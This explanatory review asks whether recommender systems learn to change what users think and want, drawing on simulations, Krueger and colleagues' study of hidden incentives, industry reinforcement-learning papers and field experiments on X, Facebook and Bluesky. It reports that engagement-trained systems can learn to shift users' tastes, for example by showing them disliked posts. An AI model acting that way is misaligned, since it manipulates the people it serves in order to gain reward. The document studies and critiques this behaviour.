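In a 2022 paper, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues used a more detailed model of how people change. They represented each taste and each post as a direction on a circle, measured in degrees. A post produces an engagement of 1 if it points the same way as the user's taste, 0 if it is at right angles to it, and −1 if it points the opposite way.

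At each step the recommender offers a mixture of posts and the user picks one. Users tend to pick posts that match their tastes, some more consistently than others. The researchers made this consistency depend on the user's taste, represented as an angle, with a low peak at 80 degrees and a peak four times as high at 270 degrees. Under their formula, an evenly mixed feed would get an average engagement of about 0.45 from a user at 80 degrees and 0.86 from one at 270 degrees. All the users started near 130 degrees, much closer to the lower peak.

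Users' tastes also change, following a rule the researchers adapted from a theory in economics. Users expect their future feeds to be filled with posts like the most common ones in their current feed, and their tastes drift towards what such feeds would satisfy. A recommender can therefore draw people towards a taste by filling their feeds with posts that suit it.

When shown random posts, users mostly drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning pushed them towards the more profitable peak and gathered most of them in one place. A myopic recommender had the same effect, but much weaker. Carroll and colleagues then used three measures to score the posts that users chose.

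| Tastes used to score the posts | Myopic recommender | Reinforcement-learning recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The tastes users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The tastes they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes they would have had with random posts | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The reinforcement-learning recommender did 31% better on engagement, the usual measure. But judged by the tastes users began with, the posts they ended up choosing were worth nothing to them. A company that measured only engagement would see only the first row of the table. Carroll and colleagues propose adding the measures in the other two rows to the objective, to keep users close to what the paper calls "safe shifts".

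The researchers also had a recommender practise on a neural network that had learned from records of past interactions, without giving it the true rules by which users changed. When they tested it on the original simulated users, it scored 6.40 for engagement, still above the myopic recommender, and −1.24 by the users' initial tastes. A system can therefore learn from records alone to shift preferences, at least when those records are informative. These records were informative because the policies that produced them had varied the feeds at random. The researchers also assumed they knew how a user's taste determines the choice of a post, which no platform knows exactly.

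### What the simulated users leave out

In both simulations, the researchers decided in advance that people would change and that some changes would increase engagement. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real settings may differ. If they had made users equally consistent wherever their preferences lay on the circle, the recommender would have had much less incentive to move them to 270 degrees.

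The two models make different assumptions about how people respond to what they see. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users move away from opposing views, so the recommender makes left-wing users more left-wing by showing them right-wing posts. Carroll and colleagues' users move towards whatever fills their feeds, as do users in Lankireddy's model (*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, 2024). If real people did the same, showing right-wing posts to left-wing users would make them less left-wing, and the three-stage strategy would fail. Real people may respond either way, depending on the person and the post. A recommender could learn to exploit either pattern, but we could not use one of these simulations to predict which posts it would choose.

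The simulated users also lack some ordinary defences. Carroll and colleagues' users must pick a post at every step and cannot close the app. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, nothing outside the feed affects anyone's opinions during the 30 recommendations, whereas a real user might talk to a friend or get bored with politics. The scale is also small. Carroll and colleagues could train each recommender on a laptop in less than half an hour.

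Realistic simulated users are at least as hard to build as a good recommender, according to *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021), and simplified ones are more useful for testing how a system behaves in extreme cases. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) adds that researchers' methods vary so much, and are explained so little, that other people have trouble interpreting or repeating the results. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which reviews such work, also concludes that modelling choices critically shape the outcome.

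The simulations show that software with no concept of a person can learn to change simulated users, and that a reward for clicks can teach it to do more than serve existing tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had only counts of posts and clicks, and it learned to fill a quarter of a session with posts its users disliked. But simulations cannot supply the values that determined the result of the worked example: how often a post changes a real person, how long the change lasts, and how many more clicks it brings.

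## Does a system trained only to predict the next click have the same incentive?

If engineers train a model only to predict the next click, its training does not reward it for changing users. Users may still change, and engineers who compare several such models may end up keeping one that changes them in ways that increase profit. Some companies also train models directly on users' later behaviour.

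### What training on the next click rewards

Suppose a model predicts a 30% chance that a user will click a partisan post, and the user clicks. Training compares the prediction with the click and adjusts the model so that it would have predicted a slightly higher chance. The adjustment can't change what the user did, so training never selects adjustments for their effect on users.

The ranking step is just as short-sighted. In the earlier example, a myopic recommender with accurate predictions would keep showing hobby posts, even if a hundred partisan posts would have brought more clicks in total, because it does not give up immediate clicks to change the user's taste. If an election suddenly made the user more likely to click partisan posts than hobby posts, it would switch at once.

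Still, the model would make fewer mistakes if its users were easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) start from this point in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change that a system causes in its own input data, for instance when a feed drives away the users it predicts badly. They say an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learning method would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training. Ordinary training hides the incentive to change users but does not remove it, so a model trained by a different method might learn to act on it.

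### Playing against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues checked this with "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly act on any incentive that its training does not hide. In one, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
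| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained their learners to maximize only the current reward, so a learner passes the test by defecting. Cooperating means accepting less now for more later, like showing partisan posts in the earlier example.

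With ordinary training, the learners almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, but in large populations with frequent copying, many learners cooperated. Each learner still adjusted to the current reward, but those that had cooperated in earlier rounds tended to have higher scores when the copying took place, so cooperation spread.

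The other unit test is closer to predicting clicks, because the learner's only task is to predict accurately. It predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero next time. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier. Ordinary learners again passed, but large populations often failed.

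The longer view that copying provides explains only part of the cooperation. Some learners cooperated even when the copying step compared rewards from a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperation and high rewards occur together. Q-learning made the same mistake and cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, even though it was set to ignore future rewards and ran without a population. But the researchers had given it an unusual starting point, and without that it always defected.

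### Why swapping worked in one place and not another

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up reward now leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it no longer outscores the others. In the unit tests, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, except that some small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

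The researchers also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article makes users more interested in articles of that type. How often users visit depends on how much the top article interests them. A small neural network predicts which article each visitor will click.

The researchers ran 20 trials with populations of 20 learners, copying the learners that predicted most accurately. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. Because better predictors might change users more, the researchers also compared learners at equal accuracy. Population-based training was still associated with more change above 60% accuracy, but with less change below it.

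Users changed under ordinary training too, because the researchers had built change into the environment. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up the whole audience. The extra change appeared reliably only in settings where the mix of users changed faster than their interests did.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in this environment. In the unit tests, every copy of the environment follows the same simple rules, and the right move is the same in all of them. The 20 copies of the recommender started with identical users but developed different audiences, so a learner that had adapted to one audience could be wrong about the next. Krueger and colleagues think this is why context swapping failed. It mainly made learning harder for the learners without population-based training.

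### Keeping whichever version wins a long test

A/B testing resembles population-based training, because engineers compare several versions of a recommender and keep the one with the best results. If they judge the versions by clicks or visits over several weeks, they may keep one that happened to change its users, even though its training rewarded only accurate predictions.

Suppose one version shows only hobby posts, and another, because of a small error in its predictions, shows only partisan ones. As before, one partisan post in 500 permanently changes the user. If users see five posts a day, the hobby version gets more total clicks for the first two weeks, and the partisan version overtakes it on the fifteenth day. The engineers would keep the hobby version after a one-week test but the partisan version after a one-month test, so the length of the test acts as a horizon, whatever the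 horizon of the models.

Wang and colleagues, engineers at Pinterest, describe selection of this kind. They use search software, outside the ranking model, to find weights on its predictions that keep immediate engagement steady and improve measures related to retention. In one case, they penalised pins that people open and abandon within a second. Overall results improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention getting worse among users outside Pinterest's core group. The engineers lowered the limit to half a second for those users, and a month-long test of the new version went well. The same procedure would also favour a version that raised retention by changing users' tastes, although this case is no evidence that anyone's tastes changed, and the new version was probably an improvement for users.

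Teams may not need long tests to select for long-run effects. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a method developed at Huawei that uses short tests to estimate a change's lasting effect and the remaining value of the users it affects. They warn that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, but still lose value because some users leave.

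A/B testing probably selects less strongly than the unit tests did, and even there cooperation became common only with large populations and frequent copying. A company compares a few versions, waits weeks for the results, and can only keep behavior that one of those versions already shows. Population-based training also copies a learner's exact parameters, while engineers often retrain a winning model on new data, which may remove whatever accidental error helped it win. The ranking weights and the objective are more likely to survive retraining.

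A company could imitate context swapping by randomly reassigning users to versions every day, so that no version kept the benefit of the users it had changed. Each day's groups would be random samples of the same people, which avoids the toy recommender's problem of separate audiences. But the company would also stop seeing good long-term effects, such as people returning because they have come to trust the feed, and detecting those effects is a large part of the reason to run long tests.

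### Feedback loops without an incentive

A feed can push its users to extremes even if nobody selects among models and nothing rewards the change. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in each item as a number, with larger numbers making a click more likely. In their simulation, a click raises the user's interest by a small fixed amount for about half the items and lowers it by that amount for the rest. Ignoring an item changes the interest by the same amount in the opposite direction.

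Suppose an item becomes more appealing with each click. When the user's interest is 0, they click half the time, so rises and falls in interest cancel out on average. At 1, they click 73% of the time, so interest tends to rise further. At −1, it tends to fall. A few early clicks can therefore determine whether the user ends up loving the item or ignoring it.

Jiang and colleagues prove two general results about a user's interest in an item that the recommender never stops showing. The first assumes a level above which interest can always rise further and below which it can always fall further. Even a random walk meets this requirement. Under mild conditions, interest is then certain to go beyond any limit, though it may come back. The second result also assumes that each step has a maximum size and that, at extreme levels, the average drift away from the middle stays above some minimum. Interest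 then moves without limit in one direction, up or down, and does not return.

In the simulation, each recommender chose five items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. One, the "Oracle", knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five items that interested the user most. It was perfectly myopic, ignoring how a recommendation would affect later interests. Yet the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks. The "Optimal Oracle" chose items by how fast they changed the user's interest, which maximized clicks in the long run, and it pushed interests to extremes fastest by far. Two standard methods that learn from clicks were slower than either oracle. Interests drifted even when items were chosen at random, though more slowly than with any other method.

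The long-horizon recommender therefore sped up a process that also happened without it, as in the circle simulation described earlier. If we see only that a user's feed has narrowed to five subjects, we can't tell which kind of recommender produced it.

Making the Oracle slightly less accurate sped up the drift, because random errors led the recommender to items that reinforced themselves faster than its original choices. Larger errors slowed the drift. Jiang and colleagues recommend continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that a recommender need not show any one item too often. The many new posts on social media platforms may not be enough, because an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and a feed can keep serving partisan politics without ever repeating a post.

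These results depend on interest reinforcing itself. Jiang and colleagues also consider a simple case in which interest is pulled back towards a resting level, and there it stays bounded whatever the recommender shows. They note that researchers cannot observe interests directly, so it is hard to tell which case describes real users.

### Training on later behaviour

By 2018, Facebook was using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the software. The previous system added up weighted probabilities, much like a feed ranking, and filtered notifications by the total. The new one estimates the long-term reward of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sends it if the reward for sending is higher by a large enough margin. The system is rewarded for people's activity and interactions on Facebook and penalized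 for each notification it sends. For people who manage Pages, the training data covered several weeks so that the model could learn from slow responses.

Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. It tests whether the system's actions affect some feature of the user's later state, and whether that feature helps predict reward. If no feature meets both conditions, a myopic method is enough. The feature could be as ordinary as how recently the person opened the app, so passing the check does not mean that notifications change tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans require a similar link between actions, user state and reward before they call user tampering learnable.

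YouTube has published papers on several systems of this kind. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one that uses reinforcement learning to choose among millions of videos and corrects for the fact that YouTube recommends several at once. The method changed watch time by less than 1% in live tests.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a more direct comparison on YouTube's homepage. The existing ranker scored videos partly by predicted immediate engagement. The researchers replaced this prediction with an estimate of total engagement over a fixed, undisclosed number of days. During training, the target for a clicked video was its immediate engagement plus the predicted value of the user's next visit to the homepage, discounted more the longer the user took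 to return. The network's structure and inputs stayed the same, so the horizon was the main difference. Over three weeks, users who got the long-horizon version spent significantly more time engaged per session.

*RecoMind* (2025) compares a system that optimizes for the whole session with one that chooses each video for its immediate reward, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou that estimates the value of the whole relationship between a viewer and a creator.

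| Source | Horizon | What earns reward | Gain in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauci and colleagues | Long-term, with several weeks of data for Page managers | Activity and interactions, minus a penalty for sending | Significant, no percentage given |
| Ie and colleagues | A set number of days | Engagement | Significant rise in engagement time per session |
| *RecoMind* | One session | User satisfaction | 8.85% more videos watched, 15.81% more watches of at least ten seconds |
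| Kuaishou paper | Whole viewer–creator relationship | Interactions between the two | Watch time up 0.131%, weekly retention up 0.021% |
| *Save, Revisit, Retain* | One or seven days | Returning to saved pins | 0.95% to 1.42% more clicks on revisited pins |
| Wang and colleagues | Rest of the session | Later saves, downloads and screenshots | 0.36% more successful sessions and about 0.1% more weekly users, from rewarding downloads and screenshots |

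The sizes of these gains are hard to compare. YouTube tested its long-horizon ranker against a highly tuned production model, while RecoMind was tested against a greedy version of the recommender, which may have been easier to beat. Kuaishou considers even a 0.02% rise in retention highly significant because it has so many users.

The gains also don't show that anyone's tastes changed. A session can last longer because the recommender put videos the viewer already liked in a better order. Pinterest comes closest to openly rewarding a change in interests. In a separate experiment, its engineers doubled the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with a pin unlike any of their recorded interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more "use cases", Pinterest's term for different kinds of interest, rose by 0.18%. That increase may include people who already had those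 interests as well as people who developed new ones.

### How common are long horizons now?

Ie and colleagues wrote in 2019 that practical recommenders mostly predicted immediate responses. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), Xu, Chung and colleagues described a shift at Google and elsewhere towards long-term experience, and looked for early behaviour that could stand in for whether users come back. In *Learned Ranking Function* (2024), Wu and colleagues report that YouTube has deployed a system that uses short-term predictions to arrange videos to maximize long-term satisfaction.

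But myopic training is still widespread. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues at the Russian company VK wrote in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (July 2026) that engineers typically use myopic objectives to train the models that gather candidates for ranking. Pinterest tested its new rewards in search, related pins and notifications against models that predicted only immediate engagement. A system trained with reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily have a long horizon either. According to Matveev and colleagues, two recent systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use reinforcement learning mainly to align with a ranking model's scores.

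Their own method does optimize for a whole listening session, though they have tested it only on recorded data. Each track counts for 90% as much as the one before. If we apply the same discount to the earlier example, partisan posts score higher than hobby posts only if more than about one in 126 partisan posts changes the user. If only one in 500 does, hobby posts score higher however long the session lasts.

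Company papers are a skewed sample, because companies are more likely to publish systems that worked. Judging by these papers, large platforms now often add rewards for later behaviour to their predictions of immediate responses, but these rewards usually cover a session or a few days. Engineers often run longer tests to decide which version to keep. Pinterest ran tests of three to four weeks on its session rewards and a two-month test on its reward for returning to saved pins. A slow change in taste might therefore affect which version the engineers keep, even if it came too late to affect the model's training.

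## Do real feeds change what people think and want?

Americans prefer chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first, to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, according to a 2026 poll in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 44% prefer the algorithm and 38% prefer chronological order. Heavy use may have given these people a taste for algorithmic feeds, or people who already liked such feeds may spend more time on social media because of them. The poll can't show whether the preference or the heavy use came first.

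Researchers can get around this problem by randomly assigning people to different feeds, but they don't all measure the same outcome. Suppose a feed starts showing a man more posts about crime. His exposure has changed, even if he ignores them. If he starts commenting on them, his behaviour has changed too. If he comes to think that judges are too lenient, his attitude has changed. His preferences have changed only if he now wants something different, for instance if he would rather read about crime than football when the feed offers plenty of both. Researchers could look up the preferences of the simulated users described earlier, but they have to infer real people's preferences from surveys and clicks.

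### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced people's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

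Other teams in the same collaboration showed people fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources, or no political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as robust null effects on various political attitudes.

However, people who kept the algorithmic feed spent part of the experiment on an unusual version of it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its feed after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not account for them. This is a good reason not to treat the comparison as a test of Facebook's ordinary algorithm, particularly for exposure to misinformation, but it does not show that people's attitudes would have changed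 if Facebook had left the algorithm alone.

### Switching it on

Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had presumably been using an algorithmic feed for years. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X also included people who were not using one. In the summer of 2023, 24% of their participants were using X's chronological "Following" feed, and the rest were using the default, the algorithmic "For you" feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

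A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey. About half of the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed had switched to the algorithm, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the algorithm had switched to chronological order. The table compares those who switched with those who stayed, in percentage points. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant.

| Outcome | What it measures | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
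|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | Behaviour | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans, such as crime | Attitude | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | Attitude | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | Attitude | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | Behaviour | +3.7 | +0.2 |

When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved people by 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Three times as many people were in this half of the experiment, so the researchers would almost certainly have noticed if switching the algorithm off had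 undone the whole effect of switching it on.

Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly they felt about their own party than about the other. The changes in opinion seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though there were too few people to test this reliably.

These are mostly changes in attitude. Policy priorities come closest to preferences, because someone who now puts crime first wants the government to do something different. But a person can also change priorities after learning something new, or after seeing so many posts about crime that it comes to mind first. The survey had no question about whether people now wanted to see different posts.

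The experiment is good evidence that X's feed influences its users, but it provides little evidence about whether the objective rewards this influence. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, but they may have done so because the posts were more entertaining, whether or not anyone's politics had changed.

### How both results can be right

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect and switching it off did not. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. In the algorithmic feed, the share of posts by political activists was also higher (27.3%, compared with 21.5%), while the share by news organizations was lower (11.3%, compared with 26.7%). The share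 of liberal posts hardly changed, and they were still almost twice as common as conservative ones.

People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. Suppose a woman follows 40 accounts, none of them activists, and the algorithm shows her strangers' posts until she follows four activists. If she goes back to the chronological feed, those four are still in it. Someone who has used the algorithm for years has already followed accounts this way, so switching it off takes away less of what they care about. If Facebook works the same way, the people Guess and colleagues studied had already done this too.

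The researchers tested part of this explanation by comparing the chronological feeds of both groups at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts in that feed from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm, a relative increase of 60%. The estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points), but it shows a change in behaviour that would persist after people stopped using the algorithmic feed, because they stay subscribed to the accounts they have followed.

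The evidence about which accounts people followed is more limited than the evidence about attitudes. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers collect this information. Among them, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed, a difference of about ten people.

The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the start from those who had chosen the algorithmic one. They were slightly older and more likely to have a degree. They also used X slightly more often, which differs from the pattern for heavy users in the YouGov poll. The researchers found that the results held after weighting the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could have affected both which feed people chose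 and how they reacted to a new one. A stricter test would turn the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people.

Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the explanation, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarized. But those people also gave up everything else on Facebook, including arguments with relatives, so the result could have other causes.

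The Meta experiments show that three months without the algorithm did not measurably change the attitudes of people who were used to it. They didn't measure how the algorithm affected those people when they first used it. Facebook's feed may also affect people differently from X's, since people are more likely to use X for politics.

### Changing some of the posts

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once. Other researchers have changed only certain kinds of post.

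Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube. They adjusted the recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics describe, which show people more and more of one side. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

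This is good evidence against large, immediate effects, but it can't rule out slow ones. In the earlier worked example, one partisan post in 500 permanently changed a user. At that rate, five partisan videos would change about 1% of viewers, too few for an experiment of this size to detect. But if the change were permanent, a year of such videos could affect a large share of viewers. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

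*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), later published in *Science*, reports an experiment on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in each person's real feed. Within ten days, this had a small effect on people's feelings about the other party, about two points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect did not detectably differ between Republicans and Democrats.

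So hostile posts can affect how people feel, but Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithm as a whole with a chronological feed and found no effect on affective polarization. The two results could both be right if X's algorithm changed people's exposure to such posts less than the browser extension did. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also cautioned that the reranking experiment covered a short, heated period on one platform, and only people who used X through a web browser.

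Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave each person either the usual ranking or one of five alternatives. One moved up posts showing qualities such as curiosity or compassion, and another added news from a range of credible sources. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100.

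The researchers point out that this gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. The comparison helps show the size of the effect, but it could mislead if the effect fades when people remove the extension. Two other preregistered outcomes changed. People reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms, and spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

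The extension worked only on desktop computers, so anyone who also used a phone still saw the usual ranking there, which probably made the effects smaller. Survey responses also fell from 16,823 at the beginning to 3,739 at the end, though the people who dropped out did not differ detectably from those in the final sample.

Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can run the whole ranking themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady, with 2,000 American users over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Each user saw either a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed that reduced the influence of very frequent and toxic posters. Compared with chronological order, engagement ranking increased the amount of moral outrage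 and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

People with the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. These attitudes are beliefs about other people. The participants' own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly over the two months. The feed that limited extreme posters reduced people's exposure to toxic posts, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

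### Posts that clash with people's values

A feed may also show people posts they disagree with because they respond to those posts. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes an August 2026 *PNAS* study of 715 American X users. Participants completed a survey on 19 values, including humility and hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds on the same values.

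Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), first author Ziv Epstein attributes this mainly to replies. Replies made up just 6.8% of participants' interactions, but he explained that people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and that the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from likes.

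The study compares people's exposure and behaviour with what they say they value. The researchers collected the feeds in September and October 2024 but did not assign anyone a different feed, so they could not test whether the feed changed anyone's values. A post that clashes with someone's values also isn't necessarily unwanted, since a person who cares about nature may want to read an oil company's announcement in order to oppose it.

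The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and Epstein says the reason is unclear. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may be more likely to reply to posts they disagree with. The algorithm may also favour certain values for everyone. The researchers write in Fast Company Middle East that X tended to promote posts that favoured tradition, obedience to rules or public safety, and to push down posts about caring for people or the environment. Readers who care most about the environment would then see more of a mismatch, however they behaved.

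But *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that engagement feeds favoured individualistic values, which is hard to reconcile with an emphasis on tradition and rules. When participants ranked posts by values they had chosen, the new order was unrelated to the order in the engagement feed. If the feed had systematically favoured posts that clashed with those values, posts near the top of one order should have tended to fall near the bottom of the other. Researchers agree more that engagement is a poor guide to people's values than they do about which values it promotes.

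X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied on X that the finding was "no longer true". He wrote that the model predicting replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts designed to make people angry), because angry replies led people to see more of the same. He added that in July 2026 X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait about tenfold.

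In a weighted sum, this change would lower strangers' posts in the ranking by raising the scores of friends' posts. Suppose the weight for a reply is 5, and a user has a 4% chance of replying to a stranger's insult and a 1% chance of replying to a friend's photograph. Before the boost, replies add 0.20 to the insult's score and 0.05 to the photograph's. The boost raises the photograph's 0.05 to 0.75 and leaves the insult's 0.20 unchanged.

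Bier's reply supports the researchers' explanation of what the feed had been doing. He says X has fixed it, but his post gave no data on the size of the reduction. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the reporter had not noticed an improvement, but one person's feed is also weak evidence.

### A recommender that learned more about its users

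*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The results suggest that when people use an app more after a change to their feed, the cause may be something other than a change in the people themselves.

In spring 2022 the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. It randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When a user in this group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign week, the software slightly raised the scores of the reminder videos until one had appeared in that person's feed. Everything else in the feed followed the usual rules. The researchers then compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others.

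The campaign backfired. During that week the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group late at night, and 2.18% more overall. These averages cover everyone in each group, though only about 18% of the treatment group and 2% of the control group received a reminder. The bonus ended with the campaign, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and then the difference became too small to detect.

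The researchers attribute the lasting increase mainly to the recommender, which had been underestimating some people's interest in celebrity videos. The reminder gave these people a rare chance to respond to a celebrity video, and the recommender could use their response to improve later recommendations.

To test this, the researchers looked at 38 categories of video. Games, anime and sports, which fans of celebrity videos also tended to see, took up a larger share of the treatment group's feeds, and cars and books a smaller one. In general, the more closely a category had been associated with celebrity videos before the experiment, the more its share grew.

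After the reminders, people became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, with no clear link to celebrity content. The researchers think the software had become better at choosing videos within each category. They also considered whether the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, but the increase would then have been largest for celebrity videos and similar ones.

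Another of their tests is less convincing. They expected celebrity recommendations to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of such content, because the software should have had the most left to learn about them. The estimates followed this pattern, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

This evidence is about exposure and behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a change in the users. They note that people did not spend more time on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't choose. If users had grown more attached to the platform, they might have watched more of these too. But someone who had merely formed a habit of watching short videos at 2 a.m. might not watch more live streams either. The platform could separate the explanations by keeping campaign-week data out of the model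 for half of the treatment group. If those people's late-night use stayed just as high, the model's learning could not be the cause.

This experiment makes a lasting rise in engagement weaker evidence that people's tastes have changed. The experiment is less of a problem for Gauthier and colleagues' results on attitudes. A recommender can raise someone's watch time by learning what they already like, but this alone would not change their answer to a survey question about Ukraine.

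### What ranking does to the supply of posts

In most of these experiments, people on different feeds draw on the same pool of posts. Clementson (2026) argues in a commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, that ranking gradually changes this pool. People who post learn which messages spread and make more of them, so the supply changes for everyone. Clementson therefore sees no contradiction between mixed findings on short-term persuasion and serious risks from ranking.

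An experiment that assigns individual users to different feeds can miss the effect of ranking on what people post, because that effect reaches both feeds. Suppose that before a platform introduced engagement ranking, 5 of every 100 posts in a feed were political attacks. Politicians then learn that attacks spread well and post twice as many, so a chronological feed now contains 10. The algorithmic feed, which favours attacks, contains 20. A researcher who compares the two feeds today will find a difference of 10, but the algorithmic feed has 15 more attacks than before ranking was introduced, and the chronological feed has 5 more.

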